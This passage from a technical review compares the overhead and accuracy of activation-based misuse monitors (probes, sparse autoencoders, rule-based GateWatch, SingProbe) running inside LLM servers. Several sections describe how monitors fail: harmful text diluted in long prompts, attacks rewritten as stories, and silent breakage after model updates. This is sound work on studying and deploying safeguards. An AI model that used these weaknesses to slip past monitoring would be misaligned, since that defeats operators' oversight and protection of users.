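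An operator needs to measure the slowdown at several request rates because a small loss of capacity matters more when the server is near its limit. Without monitors, Spanioli and David's server could handle 11.2 requests per second. A monitor that took 3% of this capacity would leave about 10.9. At a load of 5 requests per second, users would notice almost nothing. At 11, the server would just keep up without the monitor, but with it, a backlog of requests would grow for as long as the load lasted. A sensible set of tests includes light, typical and near-limit loads, and measures the highest rate that the server can sustain with and without the monitor.

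At each load, the operator should record the median, 90th and 99th percentiles of time to first token and of the wait between tokens. The 99th percentile needs many requests, especially for time to first token, which is measured only once per request. A run of 250 requests with 128-token answers has about 32,000 waits between tokens, so about 320 fall in the slowest 1%. The slowest 1% of times to first token is only two or three requests.

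KV-cache capacity is easier to measure because the server fixes it at start-up, and the operator can compare the number of blocks in the two runs. At least one test should use conversations long enough to fill the cache. Blum and colleagues use prompts and answers of 6,000 tokens each for this.

Measuring small differences in speed takes repeated runs. Blum and colleagues run each configuration ten times, discard the first three runs as warm-up and report 95% confidence intervals for the rest. Even so, Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some monitors than without any. The researchers traced this to the monitors' extra code and buffers, which had changed how the model's data lined up in memory. The same effect can also hide a real slowdown, so operators should be wary of any difference of about 1%.

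Checking that the monitor still works is also worthwhile. A monitor that only reads activations should leave the model's answers unchanged, and Blum and colleagues confirmed that OrigaMI's output matched plain vLLM's token for token when no monitor altered the activations. The monitor's verdicts may differ slightly from those of research code, because a server rounds numbers differently. Spanioli and David compared 7,014 verdicts from their rule-based monitors with those of a reference program and found 14 differences.

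Random weights are good enough for timing a probe, since the calculation takes equally long whatever their values, but not for timing a cascade, because its running time depends on how often the first monitor raises an alarm.

### Results that mislead

Some published overhead figures leave out most of the overhead an operator would incur. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, report zero measured overhead for a probe that checks whether an AI agent is stuck in a loop. They define overhead as the monitor's own running time divided by the total time of agent and monitor. The agent's program extracts the activations while it generates text, so any delay from extraction counts as the agent's time. Suppose extraction lengthened a step from 10 seconds to 12, and the probe then took a millisecond. The true overhead would be 20%, but the formula would give less than 0.01%. The real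 delay may well have been small, but the formula would miss even a large delay from extraction.

A slow baseline can also hide how much time a monitor adds. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested five probes that detect made-up answers from Llama-2-7B. They timed each probe on saved activations and also reported throughput with generation included. Generating an answer took 4.33 seconds on average, so throughput was 0.231 queries per second for all five probes, even though the slowest probe took 5.62 milliseconds per answer in batches and the fastest took 0.15, a 37-fold difference.

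The difference would matter on a busy server. At 11.2 requests per second, the rate Spanioli and David's server could sustain, each request takes up about 89 milliseconds of GPU time. The slowest probe would add about 6% to that and the fastest about 0.2%. This comparison is rough because the models and answer lengths differ, but it shows how much the percentage slowdown depends on the speed of the baseline. Salehmohamed and colleagues don't report a run without extraction, so their total does not show how much collecting activations from all 32 layers added to it.

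Comparisons between extraction tools need similar care. Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI's overhead is up to two orders of magnitude lower than that of existing frameworks, which is a good reason to prefer it to a hook. But an operator deciding whether to run a monitor at all needs the comparison with plain vLLM, to which OrigaMI adds a few per cent of overhead. Blum and colleagues also warn that times to first token are not directly comparable between TransformerLens and vLLM. In their tests, TransformerLens's time was 98% lower, although its throughput was far worse.

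## Running probes on activations the model already computes

A linear probe can be small because the served model has already turned the text into vectors in which a property such as harmful intent is often easy to detect. The probe scores each token, but an operator needs one verdict per request. The method of combining the scores hardly changes the compute but greatly affects how many attacks the probe misses.

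### Combining scores over tokens

The simplest way to reach a verdict is to average the token scores, (1/n) Σ s_j with s_j = w·x_j. The server keeps a running sum and a count to compute this mean. However, harmless text dilutes harmful text. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and all others score −1, the mean is +0.2 in a 500-token prompt but −0.88 in a 5,000-token prompt with the same harmful passage.

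The maximum, max_j s_j, requires storing only one number and avoids this dilution, but a single unusual token can push it over the threshold, and longer prompts contain more such tokens. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would raise a false alarm on about 1% of 1,000-token prompts and almost every 900,000-token prompt.

A moving average is a compromise. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic, compute

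E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_{j−1}, with E_0 = 0 and α = 0.5,

and take the highest E_j as the verdict. A token's influence halves with each step, so the average reflects only the last few tokens, and an isolated spike counts for half its height. The server carries the current average and the highest value so far. Cunningham and colleagues train the weights on the mean and switch to the moving average only when the probe runs, so training needs just one averaged vector per example.

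They also tried a suffix probe, which adds a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and scores only the last token of that question. The probe keeps no state between tokens, but the model has to process the extra text. They estimate that this takes about 3% of the model's compute. Unlike the other two probes, the suffix probe also adds latency.

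### Small networks and attention heads

A weighted sum can miss properties that depend on combinations of entries. Kramár and colleagues therefore first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. For an activation of 3,584 entries, the network takes about 370,000 multiply-accumulates, roughly a hundred times as many as a linear probe but only 0.004% of those in a forward pass through Gemma-2-9B.

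Their attention probes then replace the plain mean with a weighted one. Each attention head has two learned vectors: q, which measures how relevant a token is, and v, which measures how strongly it points to an attack. If y_j is the small network's output at token j, the head's output is

A = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j),

and the probe adds up the outputs of its heads. Attention inside a language model has to look back at every earlier token because each new token brings a new query. Here q never changes, so the server can update the result as it goes. It keeps A and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives with output y, it computes

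Z_new = Z + exp(q·y), and then A_new = A + (exp(q·y)/Z_new)(v·y − A).

The server stores two numbers per head, so a probe with ten heads needs twenty, however long the text is. In practice, it stores the logarithm of Z because Z itself could grow too large to represent.

Attention weights delay dilution but don't prevent it. If the relevance score q·y is 5 points higher for 100 harmful tokens than for all the others, each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful passage then receives 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

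Kramár and colleagues designed two alternatives for long prompts. MultiMax takes each head's highest value over all tokens and adds these up:

Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

The first design stores one number per head. The other design, the max of rolling means, computes the attention-weighted mean within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Distant text can't dilute a window's mean, and one odd token has less influence than on a plain maximum. The server must store the relevance and value scores of the last ten tokens for each head. For ten heads, that is about 200 numbers, or less than 1 KB per request.

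### Reading several layers

A linear probe that reads several layers needs a set of weights for each, but it still only has to store a running score. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads the last prompt token at every layer to predict whether the model needs an outside tool. Extracting the activations and scoring them took between 0.35 and 0.69 milliseconds per request on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest probe had eleven times as many weights as the smallest but took less than twice as long, so most of the delay was probably the fixed time needed to start GPU operations.

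Nonlinear probes on many layers can take much more memory if they average the activations before applying a small network. The server then has to store a whole vector, or the network's intermediate sums, for every layer. If the network runs on each token and the server averages its outputs, the server stores only one number. Spanioli and David tested 1,000 probes that used small networks or SAEs on averaged activations from all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. These probes stored 439 to 588 KiB per request and reduced throughput to between 66% and 81% of the unmonitored server's and KV-cache capacity to about 70%. Streamed linear probes that read the same layers kept about 96% of throughput.

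Running 1,000 small-network probes at 8 requests per second raised the 99th-percentile time per output token by 23.7%, more than twice the rise for the same number of linear probes. An operator running only a handful of probes would see a far smaller slowdown.

### Google DeepMind's probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash with probes that they wanted to train on short prompts and use on long ones. Their usual training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the activations for a training set of such prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory. When the researchers did train on long prompts, moving the data in and out of memory raised the training cost 22-fold.

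They then measured nine error rates on data that differed from the training set. Four were false-alarm rates on ordinary short requests, ordinary long requests, harmless security questions and harmless multi-turn security conversations. The other five were rates of missed attacks, which included conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. They made long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data with no long prompts.

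The table gives some of the results. The last column is a weighted average of all nine error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
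| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Max of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. The moving average and MultiMax probes caught nearly all of them but raised many false alarms, and the moving average also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. The max of rolling means did well at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, without any long training examples, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that did equally well, with a weighted error of 2.5%.

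The choice of probe design affected the error much more than the random starting point did. The researchers trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the one with the best validation result. Choosing the best copy instead of a typical one lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 4 points.

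The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. Its weighted error was lower than that of the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 3.7%, and slightly higher than those of Flash and Pro. The published averages understate the gap because they match a weight of 2 for each missed attack, while the paper's formula gives 5. With a weight of 5, the errors are about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, and the mean linear probe falls behind the moving average.

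Which kind of monitor misses fewer attacks also depends on the type of attack. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about twice Flash's rate. An attacker who can freely rephrase requests would therefore often get past the probe.

The study by Kramár and colleagues is the best evidence that such probes are practical for a large service, because Google now runs them in public versions of Gemini. However, they do not report how much latency the production probes add. They also tested the probes only on prompts, so their error rates don't apply to a monitor that reads the model's answers.

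### Retraining one layer of the model

An operator who wants more accuracy than a probe offers can reuse most of the served model and retrain only the end of it. Cunningham and colleagues copied the final layer of a large Claude 3 model and trained the copy to output "harmful" or "not" after a question about the prompt. The original final layer still produces the model's answers, so the retraining can't affect them.

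The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier safeguard. The score was the share of harmful prompts caught, averaged over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The classifier with one retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needed about 25% of the large model's operations. Cunningham and colleagues put the retrained layer at 4.25% of those operations, but this figure is only illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose the model's architecture. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The moving-average probe, which would need 0.1% by the same kind of illustrative estimate, performed between separate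 classifiers that needed 2% and 9%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which needed 0.6%.

A retrained layer takes more memory than a probe. It can't use the keys and values that the original layer stored because its attention step has new weights. The server therefore has to keep a second set for that layer while it checks the prompt, which adds about 3% to the KV cache in a model with 36 layers of equal size. The classifier also delays the answer, since the model has to process the added question. A small separate classifier takes more compute, but it can run at the same time as the main model and doesn't have to delay the first token.

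The comparison may make the retrained layer look better than it is, for two reasons. The attackers who wrote the test prompts were targeting other models and safeguards, so nobody had tried to fool these classifiers. The separate classifiers might also have done better with more training data, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, pairs probes with a classifier that uses more compute.

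### SingProbe on a loaded server

The Gemini and Anthropic studies estimate cost from the amount of computation, while *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures it on a running server. SingProbe is an open-source probe from the Chinese company Ant Group that runs inside SGLang and vLLM. It joins the activations from an early, a middle and a late layer of the model and passes them through an attention block. At every token it outputs ten scores: eight for the user's intent, one for whether the answer is unsafe, and one for whether it contains made-up facts.

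The team released versions for 29 open models, and each version has between 2 and 12 million parameters. The version for Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, has 5.2 million. At two bytes per weight, that is about 10 MB, which an H100 could read in about three microseconds per decode step.

For the load test, Cui and colleagues used Ling-3.0-flash with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, and kept between 1 and 32 requests running at once. They ran eight rounds at each load level and compared the server with and without the probe within the same round, so that slow drifts in the server's speed would not affect the comparison. They tested two versions of the probe, one that read only the answer and one that also read the prompt.

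Both versions raised the median wait between tokens by 0.2% to 0.5%. Running the probe on the prompt raised the median time to first token by 0.9% to 2.3%. The higher figures are mostly noise, because the 2.3% rise came at two simultaneous requests, where the standard deviation between rounds was 4.9 percentage points. At 32 requests, the rise was 1.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The slowdown did not grow much with load, but medians do not show whether the probe lengthens the longest waits.

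SingProbe's detection scores are close to those of separate safety models. Cui and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On six sets of prompts, the Ling-3.0-flash probe averaged 0.867, against 0.871 for the best separate safety model. On eight sets of answers, it averaged 0.873, against 0.860 for the best separate model. It flagged 0.01% of answers to ordinary maths, coding and general questions. The training data included the official training portions of public safety benchmarks, so SingProbe may perform worse on an operator's own traffic than on the test sets.

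The results were less certain when the model wrote its own answers. These answers had no correct labels, so Cui and colleagues judged each of four detectors by the majority vote of the other three. SingProbe had the highest F1 on Ling-3.0-flash (0.645) but the lowest on the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny (0.473). A probe depends on how well the served model represents the property it detects, so an operator of a small model may need a separate classifier.

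Reading more layers barely improved the detection of unsafe answers. AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, was 0.965 with one layer and 0.968 with three. For made-up facts, it rose from 0.775 with one layer to 0.796 with three and 0.799 with eight. An operator who only wants to catch unsafe answers could therefore read a single layer with almost no loss in AUC.

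### Probes compared with separate guard models

A guard model is a separate language model that checks requests or answers for harmful content. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three probes with three guard models on the same hardware. The served model was Llama-3.2-3B, and each probe read the activations for every token at every layer. The first simply pooled them. The second, with about 100,000 parameters, learned how much weight to give each token and layer. The third, with 35 million parameters, used full self-attention, which compares tokens with one another.

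They ran 2,000 prompts of at most 512 tokens, one at a time, and had the model generate a single token for each.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With learned-weight probe | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With self-attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
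| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The largest guard model added about 16 GB to memory use. On a server running Llama-3.1-8B, that memory would hold the KV cache for four requests of 32,000 tokens each. An operator could put the guard on another GPU, but would have to pay for that GPU too.

The difference in time is less clear because Meyoyan and Del Corro ran each guard model before the served model. An operator could run both at once and avoid much of the delay.

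The probes themselves added 12% to 52% to the time per prompt, far more than SingProbe did. Differences in the tests could explain this. SingProbe reads 3 layers, while these probes read all 28 and the input embeddings. SingProbe also ran beside a much larger model on much longer prompts, so a fixed delay was a smaller share of the total. These probes added only 3 to 14 milliseconds per prompt, which a user waiting for a long answer would hardly notice.

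The self-attention probe was the most accurate. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labeled for toxicity, it reached an F1 of 84.5 out of 100, against 80.5 for the learned weights, 73.5 for pooling and 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5. It would also be the hardest to run while the model generates its answer. The small running totals used for a fixed-query attention probe wouldn't work, because each token has its own query. The server would instead have to store extra keys and values for every token at every layer.

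### One question, fixed in advance

Each output of a probe predicts a property that the developer chose before training, and every new property needs its own labelled examples. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail without visible signs on kinds of harm missing from their training data. When they trained their probes on a different safety dataset and retested them on ToxicChat, F1 fell from 84.5 to 72.9 for the self-attention probe and from 73.5 to 53.3 for the pooling probe.

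A developer also has to recheck a probe whenever the served model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added matrices reduced it by that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning combined with lower precision did so in 54%.

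The damage varied with the property being probed. Probes for personal information suffered such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect whether a request should be refused. In these tests, Duan fixed all 111 cases that needed repair by realigning the new model's activations with the old ones, which required no new labels. The developer still needs labelled test examples to find out which probes have failed.

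Ordinary changes in server load matter less. Batch size and numerical precision slightly alter a model's calculations, and Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes under different combinations of the two. At a common 16-bit precision, changing the batch size changed at least one of the first 20 tokens in a quarter of the answers. The probes still worked despite the numerical differences, but a probe that reads answers may give a different verdict because the model wrote different text. Khatri therefore advises developers to compare verdicts example by example, because average accuracy can stay the same when verdicts flip in both directions.

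## Running sparse autoencoders: whole dictionaries and selected features

Training a sparse autoencoder takes no labelled examples, unlike training a probe, and its list of features, called a dictionary, can include concepts that the developer never thought to look for. Running the whole dictionary takes much more computation on every activation than running a probe. A monitor that uses only a few features can skip most of that computation, but it then covers only the concepts those features represent.

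### What has to run live

For an activation x, the encoder computes a score for each feature i,

z_i = w_i·x + b_i,

where w_i is the feature's encoder row and b_i is a constant. The next step sets most of the scores to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type in the Gemma Scope release, each feature has its own threshold θ_i and keeps its score only if z_i > θ_i. A top-k SAE instead keeps the k highest scores for each token and discards the rest.

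A server can compute a single JumpReLU feature from that feature's row, constant and threshold, but with top-k it has to compute every score to find out whether the feature is among the k highest. An SAE with fixed thresholds is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants only a few features.

A monitor can usually leave out the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the active features. The operator needs it only to check how much of the activation the SAE fails to capture, or to change the model's behaviour by editing a feature. Leaving it out halves the computation and the memory for weights, because the decoder is as large as the encoder.

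The encoder's output also needs memory. At two bytes each, 16,384 scores take 33 KB per token, compared with 7 KB for the activation. A pass over 8,192 tokens produces 268 MB of scores for each layer, nearly all of them zeros. The server can reuse that space for the next layer if the monitor has finished with the scores by then.

### How many rows a set of monitors needs

Spanioli and David report that an ordinary SAE probe, trained to ignore most features, uses 265 on average. Keeping only the encoder rows for those features shrinks the probe from about 113 MiB to 1.8 MiB. The saving disappears as the operator adds probes, because each one uses different rows. If each probe used a random 265 of the 16,384 rows, 10 probes would need about 15% of the encoder, 43 would need half and 1,000 would need practically all of it. Real probes overlap more than random ones, so the saving would shrink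 somewhat more slowly.

Running only selected rows of the encoder also makes the monitor harder to change. The server multiplies activations by a matrix of fixed size, so adding a feature means building a new matrix and probably recording the CUDA graph again. If the server runs the whole encoder, the operator only has to change the small classifier that reads the features.

### GateWatch's few-feature rules

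Spanioli and David designed their system, GateWatch, to need very few rows per monitor. Its monitors are short logical rules, such as "feature A fired somewhere in the text and feature B did not fire on the last token". A feature fires when its score exceeds its threshold.

Building a rule takes labelled examples, just as training a probe does. A program runs the examples through the model and records three yes-or-no values for each feature: whether it fired on the last token, whether it fired anywhere, and whether it fired at least twice. The program then ranks these values by

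r = |P(yes | positive example) − P(yes | negative example)|

and keeps the highest. From these it builds candidate rules in three ways. It converts a logistic regression into logic gates with chip-design software and prunes the result, it searches directly for short formulas, and it trains a network of adjustable gates. The candidate that does best on 100 validation examples becomes the monitor. Spanioli and David's main results use rules from the formula search with at most five gates.

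On the server, GateWatch computes each feature once, however many rules use it, and keeps only a bit or a two-bit counter per feature between tokens. Evaluating the rules takes almost no computation. A five-gate rule has at most six inputs, and so at most 64 input combinations. Its answers therefore fit in one 64-bit number, and the server looks up the right bit. Encoder rows take up nearly all of a rule's 26 KiB.

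### A load test with 1,000 monitors

Spanioli and David ran 1,000 monitors of each type beside Gemma-2-9B, using the same vLLM set-up on one A100 GPU as for linear probes. In the table, "Selected rows" means SAE probes that compute only the features they use. Throughput and KV-cache capacity are percentages of plain vLLM's, and the last column gives the rise in 99th-percentile time per output token at 8 requests per second.

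| Monitor | Weights | Throughput | KV capacity | Slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 20, last token** | | | | |
| Linear probes, streamed | 6.8 MiB | 98.1% | 99.9% | +0.6% |
| Full SAE | 115 MiB | 95.8% | 98.7% | +4.4% |
| GateWatch | 26 MiB | 97.6% | 99.9% | +1.0% |
| **All 42 layers, last token** | | | | |
| Full SAE | 4,709 MiB | 80.3% | 82.8% | not run |
| Selected rows | 1,541 MiB | 84.8% | 90.3% | +11.0% |
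| GateWatch | 30 MiB | 97.5% | 99.8% | +4.4% |
| **All 42 layers, whole prompt** | | | | |
| Full SAE | did not fit in memory | | | |
| Selected rows | 1,541 MiB | 66.1% | 72.2% | +95.5% |
| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 97.1% | 99.8% | +5.5% |

Running a full encoder at one layer reduces throughput by about 4%, which many operators could accept. Selecting rows saved no memory at that layer because the 1,000 probes together used the whole encoder, so both versions took 115 MiB. Over 42 layers, the selected rows made up a third of the full encoders, which is about what random selection would give if each probe's 265 features were spread evenly over the layers.

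Reading the whole prompt made the selected-row probes much slower. They use the highest value of each feature over all tokens, so the server has to compute about 225,000 features for every prompt token and store a running maximum for each. At two bytes per feature, these maxima take up the 439 KiB per request that Spanioli and David report. GateWatch's bits and counters take up less than 1 KiB.

The 95.5% rise in tail latency is partly a result of the test load of 8 requests per second. The server with selected-row probes could sustain only about 8.2 requests per second, 73.6% of the normal 11.2, so it was almost saturated. The server running GateWatch still had more than a quarter of its capacity free. At a lighter load, the difference in tail latency would probably be much smaller.

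The full SAE's failure to fit may also be avoidable. Spanioli and David put the activations it needs at about 10 GiB per pass, which matches the memory needed to hold the scores for 8,192 tokens at all 42 layers at once. A server that updated the running maxima after each layer and then discarded that layer's scores would need 268 MB of working space and 1.3 MiB per request. It would still have to store and run the encoders for all 42 layers, which would take a lot of memory and compute.

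Spanioli and David do not state which tokens the encoders processed in the last-token tests. Because the full SAE fit in memory in those tests, it probably ran only on the newest token of each request. That would cover every token of the answer during decode, but only the last token of the prompt during prefill. If so, the 80.3% understates the overhead of running 42 encoders on every token, especially for services with long prompts and short answers.

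The comparison also depends on the number of monitors. A full encoder takes up about 112 of the 115 MiB at one layer, so a single SAE monitor would need nearly as much memory as 1,000. A single linear probe, GateWatch rule or SAE probe with selected rows would need almost none. Selected rows therefore look worse in the test, and full encoders better, than they would to an operator with five monitors.

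Most of the monitors in the test could not have detected anything. Trained SAEs and linear probes existed only for layer 20, so Spanioli and David used random weights at the other layers. They also had only 48 real GateWatch rules and created the rest by swapping in different features. These substitutions hardly affect the timings. However, the test used one model on one GPU, so larger models or other servers may give different results.

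### A faster decoder

Some monitors need the decoder, and a custom GPU program, or kernel, can run it faster. The standard method multiplies every feature value, including the zeros, by its row of the decoder matrix. If 64 of 65,536 features are active, 99.9% of that work is wasted. A sparse kernel lists the active features, fetches only their decoder rows, multiplies each by its feature's value and adds up the results.

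On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, a kernel of this type for JumpReLU SAEs cut the decoder step for 32 tokens from 0.288 to 0.115 milliseconds, making it 2.5 times faster. A version without a safety check took 0.041 milliseconds, which was 7 times faster than the standard method. With 256 tokens, the speedups fell to 2.2 and 3.1 times. The standard method was faster once about 6% of the features were active.

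The kernel reserves space for a fixed number of active features per token to avoid waiting for an exact count. If a token has more, the kernel drops the extra ones without warning. The safety check for this forces the CPU to wait for the GPU, which a CUDA graph does not allow. An operator who wants both CUDA graphs and the fastest kernel has to reserve generous space and test on real traffic that no token exceeds it.

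On a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the speedup reached 7-fold with the check and 13-fold without it. These figures probably describe the decoder step alone. If the encoder and decoder normally take equally long, even an instant decoder would only halve the total time. This kernel doesn't speed up a monitor that runs only the encoder. Speeding up the encoder is harder, because the server has to compute the features' scores to determine which ones are active.

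### Rakuten's personal-data detector

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes an SAE monitor in commercial use. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' Japanese and English messages to its AI agent and filter them out before further processing.

The monitor runs a companion model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same messages as the model that answers the user, and reads only the companion's activations, at layer 12. It processes each activation with an encoder that has 32,768 features and never runs the decoder. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none.

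The companion model accounts for nearly all of the monitor's computation. The encoder needs about 134 million multiply-accumulates per token, less than 2% of a forward pass through the 8-billion-parameter model. The system splits messages into pieces of 128 tokens that overlap by 32, so on long messages the companion processes about a third more tokens than the text contains. An operator could avoid some of this computation by stopping the companion after layer 12 of 32, since the monitor doesn't use the later layers.

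Goodfire estimates that the detector costs a tenth as much as running GPT-5 Mini as a separate detector and a five-hundredth as much as running Claude Opus 4.1 that way, with similar accuracy. The savings come from using a small companion model, so a plain probe on the same model would share them. A probe on the model that answers the user would need no companion model, but only an operator with access to that model's activations can build one.

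An SAE probe reading the activations of the companion model, Llama-3.1-8B, detected personal data with an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers prompted the model to find the data itself.

Goodfire's researchers could not train on real customers' data, so they trained every detector on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the real personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the companion, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and outperformed them when a partial match was enough. For this task alone, it would have been the cheaper choice. Goodfire's case for the SAE is that an operator can add more detectors to the same companion at little extra cost and without affecting the existing ones.

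### Accuracy compared with plain probes

The advantage of SAE probes over plain probes at Rakuten is unusual. According to Spanioli and David, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets in 2025 and found that SAE probes do not consistently beat probes on raw activations. In Spanioli and David's own tests on 24 of those datasets, the full SAE probe averaged 81.7% accuracy, against 83.8% for the best probe on raw activations. Plain logistic regression also averaged 83.8%, and it beat the SAE probe on 21 of the 24 tasks with about a thousandth of the memory.

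This is not very surprising, because an SAE's features are computed from the activation and the encoder discards some of the information in it. A probe on the raw activation therefore has at least as much information. An SAE probe can do better only if its features help the classifier learn the right pattern from poor or scarce examples. That may have happened at Rakuten, where the training messages were synthetic. Goodfire suggests other possible reasons, including a smaller dictionary relative to the model than in most earlier studies, labels for each token instead of each prompt, and the Japanese text. On English alone, the SAE probes did not beat the probes on raw activations.

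GateWatch's short rules averaged 80.5%, 1.2 points below the full SAE probe. That gap is within the margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better. However, the rules had an advantage in this comparison because they could use every layer and token, while the SAE probe used only the last token at layer 20.

The averages also combine two kinds of task with different results. The rules beat the full SAE probe by 2.6 points on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts appear in the text, such as spotting spam. They did 5.6 points worse than the probe on 11 tasks that depend on how parts of the text relate, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is a concern for misuse monitoring because a request to scan a network may be harmless if the user runs that network, and a rule that only checks whether "network scanning" appears would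 not account for that.

An operator who wants to detect a known property as accurately as possible should therefore start with a plain probe, which also costs less to run. Choosing an SAE instead requires a reason other than accuracy.

### Readable rules and unlabelled concepts

One such benefit is that a person can read how the monitor decides. For example, a GateWatch rule that separates IT support tickets from human-resources tickets fires if either of two features is active, and one feature's label mentions employment discrimination. A developer can see why that rule would work, and can also see when a monitor relies on a coincidence in the training data, neither of which is possible from reading a linear probe's 3,584 weights.

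Other rules are short but make little sense. Spanioli and David show one that decides whether a passage answers a question, using five features with labels about technological processes, intellectual property, social activism, emergencies and punctuation. None has an obvious link to answering questions, so either the labels are wrong or the rule relies on something else that correlates with the right answer. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand such rules better than the largest weights of a linear probe.

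Running the whole dictionary also lets an operator notice concepts that nobody labelled. An operator could run a full 16,384-feature encoder and record every active feature. With about twenty features active at once, at four bytes each, the record would take 80 bytes per token, compared with 7 KB for the activation. A service with 3 billion tokens a day would store about 240 GB instead of 21 TB. After discovering a new kind of attack, the operator could look for the features it activates and search past traffic for them.

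If the server computes only selected rows, the operator has no record of the other features and would have to run the old text through the model again to get them. In GateWatch, choosing the rows also takes labelled examples, as training a probe does. A selected-row monitor is in effect a probe with readable inputs, so an operator who doesn't need to read them has little reason to choose it over an ordinary probe.

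### Reading neurons without an encoder

Several studies from 2026 suggest that an operator might get readable features without running an encoder. Each layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP, whose hidden units are called neurons. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, nearly as many as the 16,384 features in an SAE of that size, and the server computes their values anyway. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

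That view may have been too pessimistic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and its audit preliminary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is easier than a misuse monitor's task, which is to separate attacks from similar but harmless requests.

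*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Even when a neuron's output has a clear meaning, though, that may not be enough for a monitor. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer, so its activity alone would not distinguish a hacking request from a question about the Bible.

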